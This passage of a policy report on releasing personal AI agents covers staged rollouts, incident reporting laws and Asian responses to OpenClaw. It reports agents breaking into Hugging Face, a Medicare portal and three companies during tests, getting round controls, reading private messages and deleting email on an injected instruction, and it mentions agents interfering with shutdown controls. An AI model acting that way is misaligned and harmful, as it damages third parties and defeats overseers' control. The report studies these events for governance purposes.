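Several outlets repeated these stories, which can make the evidence look broader than it is. Ma (2026), in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*, repeats the employees' accounts from the Reuters investigation and adds a fuller reply from Meta. Meta said that employees test Muse to generate feedback for privacy safeguards, and that they use different versions from the public. Ma also describes the stray messages as confirmed hallucinations, but in the original report Paul could not establish whether Muse had invented the bank balances or taken them from other users.

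The Signal finding is stronger because outsiders reproduced it. Paul worked with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, who asked Muse to read Signal messages on several kinds of device. On an Android phone, it got the text from push notifications. On a Mac, it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility settings. In both cases it bypassed Meta's tool for connecting apps. Meta replied that Android users must opt in to notification access and that Mac users must confirm access twice, although one employee had found the Android permission switched on by default. Because the testers asked for the messages, their result shows that Muse could reach them, but not how often it does so unasked.

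The complaints don't give a failure rate, because nobody outside Meta knows how many tasks the employees gave the agent. Two dozen complaints could come from a very good agent that thousands of people use all day or from a bad one that they rarely use. But they show that the pilot had problems. If Meta's rule had been to stop after any serious privacy failure, the incident with the birthday photos would have stopped the launch, unless Meta had confirmed that the public version could not do the same thing.

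Muse then grew quickly. Within weeks of the launch, more than 3 million people were giving it at least one prompt a week, according to The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up agents, and a quarter of them used Muse daily, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. Ingham (2026), in *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*, reported that the total had passed 11 million by 9 November. At one task a day each, 2.5 million daily users would take about 17 minutes to complete as many tasks as the entire 1,000-user pilot.

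Meta advertised heavily to achieve that growth. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) cites an estimate that Muse's share of Meta's advertising spending rose from 23% in September to 39% in the first weeks of October. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that the company had also worked with Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week because purchases exceeded everyone's expectations. Osmonbekov reports that the average purchase was over $200. Zuckerberg did not say how far the limits rose or whether they capped each user's spending or the total that Stripe would cover. If they capped each user's spending, Meta increased the possible loss per person after a few days of evidence.

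Meta launched Muse before one of its privacy protections was ready. At the launch, it promised a "Confidential VM" for later in the year, which would encrypt each person's data and conversations with a key that only that person holds. Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* that until then, Meta's promise to keep conversations away from its advertising systems is a policy that the system itself does not enforce. Users have to trust the company to keep it. Meta could have offered Muse to a small group while it finished the encryption, but it chose to advertise the first version to the whole country.

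Muse had reached Britain by 24 November, six days after the Reuters report on Signal. That day the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, published its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), which mentions a voluntary monitoring scheme. Launching country by country gave Meta time to adapt to local law, but 11 million North Americans already had the agent, so Britain was more like an additional market than a test stage.

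The large launch gave Meta good evidence against common faults that people can see. If Muse had botched one purchase in a hundred, for example, millions of shoppers would probably have noticed quickly and complained. The launch gave much weaker evidence against faults that people don't notice, or against a single flaw that would affect every user at once.

### Agents behind a subscription

OpenAI has widened access to its personal agents, called Dots, by subscription price. It launched them in September 2026 for customers on its more expensive plans and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December, as Fortune reported that month in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, without being asked each time.

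Three months with fewer users probably gave OpenAI time to find and repair faults before the later group joined. But subscribers to an expensive plan are an unrepresentative sample. Many are professionals who use AI all day, and they may be richer and so more attractive to thieves. A price also excludes people for a reason unrelated to their safety. If OpenAI had a safety result that would have kept the $20 subscribers out, publishing it would make the rollout much better evidence.

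Anthropic began more cautiously with its browser agent, an extension that lets the Claude model click and type in a person's Chrome browser. In August 2025, it offered the agent to 1,000 subscribers to its costly Max plan. The announcement, *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), reported that in 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, 23.6% of attacks succeeded without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one early test, the agent received an email with instructions to delete messages for security reasons, and it deleted them without asking. During the pilot, Anthropic blocked the agent from some risky kinds of site, including financial services, and had it ask before actions such as purchases.

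Releasing an agent to 10 million people would be indefensible if an attack on it worked one time in nine. A release to 1,000 people is easier to defend if they have read that figure and the agent is blocked from banking sites. The safeguards also cut the success rate of a small set of browser-specific attacks from 35.7% to zero, but the set is too small for that result to prove much. Even if 30 different attacks all failed, by the rule of three the true success rate could still be as high as 10%.

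In November 2025, Anthropic reported that an attacker who adapted to the agent's defences succeeded about 1% of the time against its new Opus 4.5 model. It said this was still a meaningful risk, and it opened the extension to all Max subscribers, then to other paying customers in December. This expansion at least came with a published improvement in safety, though Anthropic had not said beforehand what success rate would be low enough.

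Those rates are out of date. Anthropic now extends Claude Code's classifier to most of its other apps, which brings in a new group of users. It has not yet published any measurements for this expansion.

### Prescriptions in Utah

A public authority can supervise the stages instead of leaving them to the company. A state-approved pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 lets an AI from the company Nolla Health write new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes three stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Until the 500th patient, a doctor reviews each decision after the AI has made it, and after that a doctor checks a weekly sample. Throughout, the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

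If none of the first 100 patients receives a harmful prescription, the upper bound on the rate of harmful prescriptions is 3%. After 500 such patients, it is 0.6%. Those rates would be alarming for a drug that can kill, but the wrong acne cream is more likely to irritate someone's skin. The small stages are tolerable because the permitted treatments are mild, and a regulator that allowed stronger drugs would need much larger stages.

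The first stage is particularly well designed. A doctor reviews every prescription and can catch a bad one before it reaches the patient, so the state can count the AI's mistakes reliably without patients being harmed. The later checks take less work but are slower to find rare errors. If the weekly sample covered one prescription in ten, for instance, it would miss about nine in ten rare errors.

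The stages prove something only if a doctor's approval would still be required for the next hundred patients after a bad record among the first hundred. Reaching a patient count doesn't by itself show that the AI is safe, because the count rises however well the AI performs.

### Driverless cars and the suspension of Cruise

California has supervised driverless cars for longer. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a human safety driver, testing without one, and offering cars to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether companies may carry passengers and charge them. The permits can restrict where, when, how fast and in what weather the cars operate. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, could at first charge for driverless rides only at night, in parts of San Francisco and at up to 30 miles an hour.

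On 10 August 2023, the commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. Within days, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while the agency investigated. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

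Cruise's cars had driven several million driverless miles by then, too few to rule out such a crash. In its recall notice that November, the company estimated that a similar collision might occur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, ruling out even the higher of those rates would have taken 30 million miles without such a collision. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation had calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than American drivers.

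The permits let California act on problems that had not shown up in the miles already driven. The DMV could shrink the fleet or take it off the road without waiting for a lawsuit. But it depended on the company for much of its information. The DMV said that Cruise had not shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman, and cited misrepresentation as one of its reasons for the suspension. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate later found that employees had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. In either case, the officials who had to decide whether to stop the rollout did not at first know about the dragging, which was the most important fact.

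### Where the comparison breaks down

A mile of driving is a fairly uniform unit, and people have driven enough miles to provide a baseline. Personal agents have no comparable unit. One task may be to add a dentist's appointment to a calendar, and another may be to negotiate the sale of a car. An agent could complete a million easy tasks and show almost nothing about how it would handle hard ones. Developers could instead count actions by type, such as payments to new recipients or irreversible deletions, and report a bound for each type.

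Car crashes are also hard to hide. They leave an injured person, a damaged vehicle and often a police report, whereas a user may never learn that her agent copied a private message. A doctor can judge an acne prescription from the patient's record, but only the designer knows whether she wanted an email to go to a particular client. An authority supervising agents would therefore need logs as well as reviewers like Utah's. It would also need users' permission to read some of those logs, which creates a new privacy risk.

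Deliberate interference matters more for AI agents than for driverless cars. A few pranksters put traffic cones on Cruise's taxis, but they had little money to gain from it. Someone who hijacks an agent with a payment card can gain a lot, and a successful method works on thousands of agents at once. A driverless car's good safety record is therefore better evidence of how it will perform on similar streets than an agent's record is of how it will perform with a larger public.

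A permit also needs a holder. Meta could hold one for Muse, as Cruise did for its cars, but nobody controls who installs OpenClaw, so its developers cannot admit users in stages. They can still stage its permissions by releasing a new version with payments, deletion and messages to strangers switched off, then changing those defaults as evidence accumulates. Experts could switch everything on from the first day, but most other people would keep the defaults.

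## What must be reported when an agent goes wrong, and how soon?

To decide sensibly whether to expand an agent's powers, a developer needs to know what has gone wrong so far, and a government can check that decision only if the developer shares what it knows. In 2026, OpenAI and Google both learned that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI disclosed one break-in a day after recognising it, while Google took nearly two months. The timing was largely up to the companies, because hardly any law clearly required them to tell anyone.

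### Three break-ins during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Agents running on those models broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts other developers' AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that a security alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to the agents, that they linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, and that the company told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

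That was fast, but OpenAI (2026) offered only preliminary findings at first. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail and that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. The report came out on 26 August, along with an independent one by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI.

OpenAI handled a break-in in Australia much worse. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, according to documents tabled in the Australian parliament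 and arranged into a timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The company told Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on press reports, adds that the agent reached four government systems in all.

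In May, the testing firm Irregular was running a hacking exercise for Google's Gemini model when Gemini got into the systems of three real companies, one of which shared its name with the exercise's fictional target. Gemini reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Irregular says that in late July it notified the AI companies involved. Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them, and said it had contacted the affected companies (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

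Both companies gave reasons for the delay. OpenAI had wanted to finish investigating before it gave Australia a detailed account, and it later apologised. Google did not regard the episode as misalignment, in which a model pursues something its developer did not intend. Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026) quotes a Google vice president, Heather Adkins, as saying that the model "acted appropriately" because it stopped. Neither explanation is much help to the affected organisations. Services Australia's server was vulnerable whether or not OpenAI had finished its investigation, and a company whose password a model has guessed needs to change it even if the model was not misaligned.

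### Failures of released products

All three break-ins happened in tests or internal research, so they are poor evidence about the agents consumers use. OpenAI had removed safeguards from the models in the Hugging Face tests. It later found that adding the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could reduce those models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

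So far, released agents have failed in smaller, more everyday ways. OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's email, and Muse arranged for a buyer to collect an item from a man who didn't know anyone was coming. Mawson reports that OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms, but doesn't say whether those agents were released products or prototypes.

Who learns of a failure depends on whether it happens in a test or in a released product. The developer owns the machines and records used in a test, but when a product fails, the first person to notice is usually a user, who may never tell the developer. With OpenClaw, the developer has no records of its own to search. A reporting duty written for laboratories will therefore miss most failures in people's homes unless it also gives users an easy way to report them.

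### What the laws require

Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, note that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its model has broken out. Three states have passed laws of their own, and the EU's AI Act contains two separate duties. Which developers and products each law covers is a complicated question in itself, but the main terms are these:

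| Law | What triggers a report | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | California's definition | Large frontier developers, to the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
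| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Essentially California's definition | Frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident" | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident" | Providers of high-risk AI systems, usually to national authorities | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |

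Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for some high-risk systems until December 2027 and for others until August 2028. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026), a company that builds a system on its own general-purpose model reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $900 million.

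Any of these deadlines would have changed what happened in Australia if the law had covered the break-in. Counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August under a 72-hour rule or by 27 August under a 15-day rule, but it did not write until 10 September. Google, which Irregular says it told in late July, would have had until the middle of August at the latest. OpenAI's disclosure to Hugging Face would have met even the 72-hour limit. The deadlines are therefore short enough, but it is difficult to define which incidents must be reported.

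### Would Hugging Face have counted?

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sets out the definitions in full, so readers can check whether the Hugging Face break-in meets each one.

California's definition of a reportable incident has four parts. One covers stealing or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Another covers loss of control of a model. Both apply only if death or injury results. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but they injured nobody.

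The law also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true. Such risks include a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, but only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The Hugging Face break-in fits the description of the attack fairly well, but nothing suggests losses on that scale.

The remaining part doesn't require actual harm and offers the best argument that California's duty applied. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes such deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, but not hacking of OpenAI, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. The agents did get round OpenAI's controls, and the company called the incident a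 "warning shot" about loss of control. But getting round a control doesn't necessarily involve deception, and how much the incident raised the risk of catastrophe is debatable. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold.

The result will be the same under New York's law, because its final version adopts California's definition. The definition in an earlier version required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, which would have excluded the case altogether.

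The EU's definition lists four kinds of harm. The break-in killed nobody and did no serious harm to anyone's health. It did not seriously and irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure, unless a site for sharing AI models counts as critical infrastructure. It may have infringed a law protecting fundamental rights if the private data included personal information about Europeans. Hugging Face had to clean up its servers and replace its credentials, which is expensive but may not count as "serious harm to property".

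Under the European Commission's non-binding guidance, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office. Fischer and Presta say that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They had no outcome to report as of 30 November. The office may have to decide whether a company can break a reporting rule by disclosing too little about an incident it may not have been required to report.

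That would be an awkward first case, because a developer that reports when in doubt and is then investigated may report less next time. But if the office accepts a report with little detail, every later report will probably have little detail too.

None of these definitions covers ordinary failures of personal agents. An agent that deletes one person's email has not caused catastrophic harm under them. The same is true if it deletes the email of 100,000 people one at a time, even though their combined losses may be far greater than Hugging Face's.

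### From the first alert to the published account

Sending a legal notice is a small part of responding well. The developer first has to notice that something is wrong, and automatic monitoring is not enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in AI cloud services in which 38.3% were reported by people rather than monitors. The developer may not notice harm that is spread thinly over many users unless those users report it.

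Part of OpenAI's trouble was that the staff who first noticed the agents' behaviour did not decide how to respond to it. In late May, a team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, other staff opened a security incident, but the leaders in charge of it did not grasp how much the agents were communicating with each other. They repaired the damage and resumed the tests. Within days the agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

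Someone then has to stop the agent. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who can halt a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Thirty minutes may be tolerable in a laboratory, but it is slow for a product like Muse. Even if each daily user gave Muse only one task a day, it would start about 52,000 tasks in that time.

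Stopping a personal agent can also do harm. If the traveller's agent has cancelled her old flight but not yet booked the new one, stopping it leaves her without a flight. A developer should be able to switch off one permission, such as payments, for all users while the agent can still read calendars. The developer should also be able to show each user which tasks the agent left unfinished.

The developer also has to keep the records. OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in almost two months late, while searching through billions of past runs, and might never have found out if it had already deleted the logs. EU law requires operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. But Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify any fields for an agent's tool calls or changes to its memory, and that six months may be too short when an attacker plants instructions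 gradually. Keeping more records puts privacy at risk, because an agent's log contains its user's private mail. Sidhu and colleagues note that removing names from such records does not reliably stop others from identifying people.

In Canberra, both OpenAI and Services Australia handled the notification poorly. OpenAI emailed a public inbox that Services Australia checked once a day, so nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. A weekend followed, and staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email was sent. A company that has broken into a government's computers could telephone rather than rely on email. With consumer agents, the developer may not know some of the people affected, such as the clients who received false invoices from the designer's hijacked agent, and the log may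 be the only record of who they are.

The last steps are to fix the cause and publish an account. The order matters, as OpenAI's experience in early July shows: it repaired what had broken before it understood what the agents had been doing. Publishing can take longer. OpenAI's first statement on Hugging Face appeared one day after it made the connection, and the full report five weeks later. This division seems sensible if the early statement tells other organisations what they need to know to protect themselves.

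### What a report about an agent should contain

An ordinary chatbot failure may need only the question and the answer. An agent may go wrong over many steps, some of them weeks apart. Pustozerova and one other editor collected the views of 23 experts from universities and companies on what a report about an attack on an agent should record. Suppose the designer's agent sends false invoices in August because of an instruction that an attacker planted in January. Some of the proposed fields would look like this:

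| Field | Entry in this invented case |
|---|---|
| Permissions and autonomy, both actual and possible | The agent could send email unattended, although the user could have required approval |
| Memory reads and writes | It saved a note from a stranger's email in January and read it in August |
| Tools and skills, with versions | An email tool, and an accounting skill updated in July |
| Sequence of steps | It opened the client list, wrote 40 invoices and sent them |
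| Delegation to other agents | A second agent wrote the invoices on the first one's instructions |

The memory record suggests that the cause dates from January, but a developer that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted the January entries by August. Someone who saw only the August email log would blame the accounting skill.

The list reflects expert judgement, and nobody has yet shown that investigators do better with it. Pustozerova and colleagues leave several problems unsolved. A report that helps an engineer reproduce the failure is different from one that a court would accept as evidence, and either may expose trade secrets or personal data. An agent's parts may run on several computers whose clocks are not synchronised, so the order of events can be uncertain. Nobody has a good method for telling whether a flaw in one agent also exists in others. Pustozerova and colleagues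 also wrote mainly about attacks on agents, in which the operator is a victim. In the Hugging Face case the agents were the attackers, but the same description of the agent would still be useful.

Sidhu and colleagues propose their own monitoring guidelines and reporting template, and ask when one incident ends and another begins. If a fault in Muse showed 100,000 users a stranger's bank balance, that could count as one incident, because there was one fault, or as 100,000, because there were that many breaches of privacy. A law that applies only above a certain amount of harm has to specify how to count incidents, and that rule may determine whether anyone reports the fault.

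### What incident databases can show

Several public databases collect such cases. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone and includes near harm as well as harm. The OECD's monitor follows reputable news media and, under the OECD's definition, counts an incident only when harm has occurred. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database focuses on agents. Mawson reports that by October 2026 it had recorded 30 incidents since 2022, including deleted databases, intrusions, financial transactions and agents that interfered with their shutdown controls.

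Other counts are much higher than thirty. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cites an account of tens of thousands of incidents of misaligned behaviour at the leading AI companies. Presumably the larger number includes many small events inside laboratories that would never reach a public database. Neither number is wrong, but they count different things, and estimating risk from either requires knowing how many tasks the agents performed.

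Use has also grown so fast that a rising count of incidents is little evidence of a rising rate. Stein's count of monthly tool downloads rose 175-fold in just over a year. If reported incidents had risen tenfold in the same period, the number per download would have fallen by about 94%. The number of reports also depends on journalists' interest. Google's three break-ins became public in September, four months after they happened, because a newspaper asked about them.

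Researchers can estimate how many incidents the databases miss from how much they overlap. If one database listed 30 incidents and another 40, and 12 were in both, a rough estimate of the total would be 30 × 40 ÷ 12, or 100. This method assumes that the two lists are independent, but databases compiled from the same newspapers will share the famous cases, so the real total would probably be higher. Calculating an incident rate would also require a measure of how much agents are used.

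The databases are still useful for questions that don't depend on how much agents are used. A single well-documented case shows that a kind of failure can happen, and several similar ones suggest that a fix isn't working. Researchers could also compare how companies respond. The delay between discovering a break-in and telling the victim was one day for Hugging Face and 29 days for Services Australia, and that comparison holds however many tasks the agents had completed. To calculate a failure rate, regulators would have to make developers report how many payments, deletions and messages their agents carry out, which developers of hosted agents could do easily.

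### Arguments against a wider duty

If the present triggers are too narrow, the obvious remedy is to require reports of more kinds of incident. An agency could keep the 72-hour notice for serious cases, read a monthly table of the rest, and ask for details of the two or three that look new. It could not investigate them all. If one Muse task in 100,000 were a near miss, 2.5 million tasks a day would produce 25 reports daily from a single product. Officials would also have to judge which reports matter without knowing the software as well as its maintainers do. OpenClaw's maintainers rejected more than half of the security reports they received in early 2026.

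Liability is a more difficult objection. On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, 15 state attorneys general wrote to tell the company to preserve its records and warn that it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. Dempsey reports that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on 20 August and California's on 30 September. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that admitting less is safer. They might even advise it to search less for incidents, since most reporting deadlines start when the developer discovers one. Some incidents could then go unnoticed, as the Australian break-in would have if OpenAI had not searched.

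For fifty years, pilots in the United States have been able to report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA removes the names, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar system could work for AI agents if the protection applied only to near misses and only to the report itself, so that a user who lost money could still sue using other evidence.

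The Gemini break-ins are a good example of what such a system would collect. The model entered three companies' systems, reportedly took nothing and stopped, so a definition of an incident based on harm would exclude them. Air safety investigators would want to hear about two aircraft that passed too close, even if everyone landed safely. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but that no widely adopted system does so for AI.

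Early reports can also help attackers. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described a flaw that the agency had not yet closed, so publishing it that day would have been unwise. Pustozerova's experts worried that the reporting system would be a valuable target, since it would hold unfixed flaws and private logs in one place. These risks are good reasons to separate telling the authorities from telling the public, and to keep the first notice short, but they don't justify a delay in telling the victim, who can't repair a flaw without knowing about it.

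A confidential report doesn't help people decide whether to connect their bank accounts to an agent. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. Because the reporting rule covers few kinds of incident and few developers, the first summaries may be nearly empty. It would be better to publish each serious case once the flaw is fixed, with the name of the product and the dates on which the developer discovered the problem and told those affected.

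OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The inquiry went further and recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents and safety findings, which would make the government less dependent on what a company chooses to disclose.

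### Australia's eighteen recommendations

The Australian government also ordered a rapid review by its own officials. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran it with several other bodies, including Services Australia, which was therefore helping to judge its own performance. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, but said the company was constructive afterwards. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations.

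The first two recommendations are that the government exchange staff and information with AI companies, and that it encourage them to do research and safety work in Australia so that it has more leverage over them. The third is that it "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and the fourth is that it explore ways to support timely reports. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) says that the list also includes options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Some countries already use such offences against corporate bribery. They generally let a court convict a company for failing to stop wrongdoing, without proof that its managers intended it. Prosecutors would then avoid having to find a human hacker behind an autonomous agent.

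The review also criticised the government's own arrangements. Officials had good procedures for malicious attacks but none for an agent that no person had sent, and they were slow to see that a minor intrusion raised larger questions. The department concluded that the technical agencies should share information faster. It also called for reducing the use of outdated technology and exposing fewer systems to the internet, both of which would also help against human hackers.

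EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that accepting the recommendations did not create a duty to report. Albanese went further than the review by announcing a regulator to enforce standards on every frontier AI company operating in Australia. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the standards would require companies to report incidents such as "misaligned behavior" quickly, with financial penalties that the government has yet to specify. Legislation could follow in 2027.

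Much will depend on which incidents the law requires companies to report. Google has already said that Gemini's break-ins were not misalignment, so if the law covered only misaligned behaviour, a company could avoid reporting an incident by classifying it as something else. The review's wording also includes "agentic cyber incidents", which would cover an agent that enters a stranger's computer without permission, whatever the developer thinks the agent was trying to do.

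## What did Asian governments do once OpenClaw was in wide use?

A regulator like the one Australia plans can fine a company for hiding a break-in by its agent, but no company runs the copies of OpenClaw on people's own machines. Asian governments faced this problem early. In March 2026, hundreds of people queued outside a tech shop in Shenzhen for help installing OpenClaw, a practice the Chinese nicknamed "raising lobsters", according to The Star's *China’s OpenClaw frenzy tests Xi’s approach to regulate AI*. By mid-March, Chinese officials had warned the public about the software, told state bodies to keep it off office computers, and offered money to start-ups that built on it.

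### China's warnings

On 10 March, China's national cyber emergency centre, CNCERT, warned that OpenClaw's default settings were weak and that attackers could take over a computer on which the agent had excessive privileges, according to TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026). The next day, the vulnerability database of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published "six dos and six don'ts", which included installing official updates, limiting exposure to the internet and giving the agent only the privileges it needs, as Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) reports. A centre under the police ministry issued a separate warning on 13 March.

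Also on 11 March, the central government warned state-run companies and agencies not to install OpenClaw on office computers, according to a Bloomberg story carried by The Star. The story cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, so it is hard to tell whether officials meant a strict ban or strong advice. Because the warning concerned office computers, an official who read work email on her own laptop could presumably still install OpenClaw there.

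Telling people not to install a program also does little about copies that are already running. UCAS, a state university in Beijing, addressed those copies in a checklist, *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*. The university told users to check whether their agent was reachable from the campus network, turn on authentication, move the agent to an account with few privileges and replace any keys it had stored. It also told them to keep the agent away from bank details and secret research data.

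On 22 March, CNCERT and an industry association published fuller guidelines for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that individuals should install OpenClaw only on a separate device, a virtual machine or a properly isolated container, and never run it with administrator rights. Under the same guidelines, cloud companies should assess the security of the machines they rent out and should build in safeguards. Singapore's later advice to individuals is very similar, although IMDA is more doubtful that a container is enough.

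The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, said it would start trial tests of agents' trustworthiness in late March and then write standards. Independent tests could help buyers who can't test an agent themselves. But OpenClaw was releasing a new version every day or two, so careful users would have replaced a version tested in March by April. A tester would have to repeat at least the most important checks on every release.

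### Why restrict and subsidise at once?

While the central agencies were issuing warnings, the cities of Shenzhen, Wuxi and Hefei announced large subsidies for start-ups that built on OpenClaw. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, drafted an offer of up to 2 million yuan (a little under $300,000). According to the summary on Caixin's page, a national computing platform offered each user 10 million free tokens, the units of text a model processes, for use with OpenClaw. The offer came the same day MIIT's database published its list of don'ts.

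Both policies can be rational, because the same agent can do far more damage in some places than in others. Suppose the agent saves each user 10,000 yuan of work a year and has a 1% chance of letting in an attacker. A start-up that keeps it on a separate machine might lose 100,000 yuan in a break-in, so its expected loss is 1,000 yuan and the agent is worth having. A tax office whose computers give access to a million people's records might lose 100 million yuan, so its expected loss is 1 million yuan, a hundred times what the agent saves.

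That argument justifies letting the start-up use OpenClaw, but a subsidy needs a further reason. One is that other companies learn from the start-up's experiments without paying for them, so without a subsidy start-ups would experiment too little. Another is the State Council's goal that adoption of agents and similar applications should exceed 70% by 2027. An official repeats that goal in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), and also names privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control as risks of agents.

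Local governments also have a self-interested reason to subsidise start-ups. Longgang would get the jobs and taxes from a successful start-up, but if the start-up leaked its customers' data, most of the victims would probably live elsewhere. A subsidy can therefore make sense for a district even if it is a mistake for the country. The two policies also conflict if a subsidised start-up sells its agent to the tax office. A district could avoid many of these problems by subsidising only start-ups that isolate their agents and pass an outside security test.

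### The Implementation Opinions of 8 May

On 8 May, three Chinese agencies issued the country's first national policy on agents, the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. The agencies were the Cyberspace Administration, MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates all 38 items. Half list uses the government wants to encourage, from diagnosing crop pests to preparing court documents. Items 6 and 11 matter most for deciding whether a release is premature.

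Item 6 calls for clear boundaries between decisions reserved for the user, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make alone. The user should keep the right to know what the agent does by itself and the final say over it, and the agent should never exceed its authorisation.

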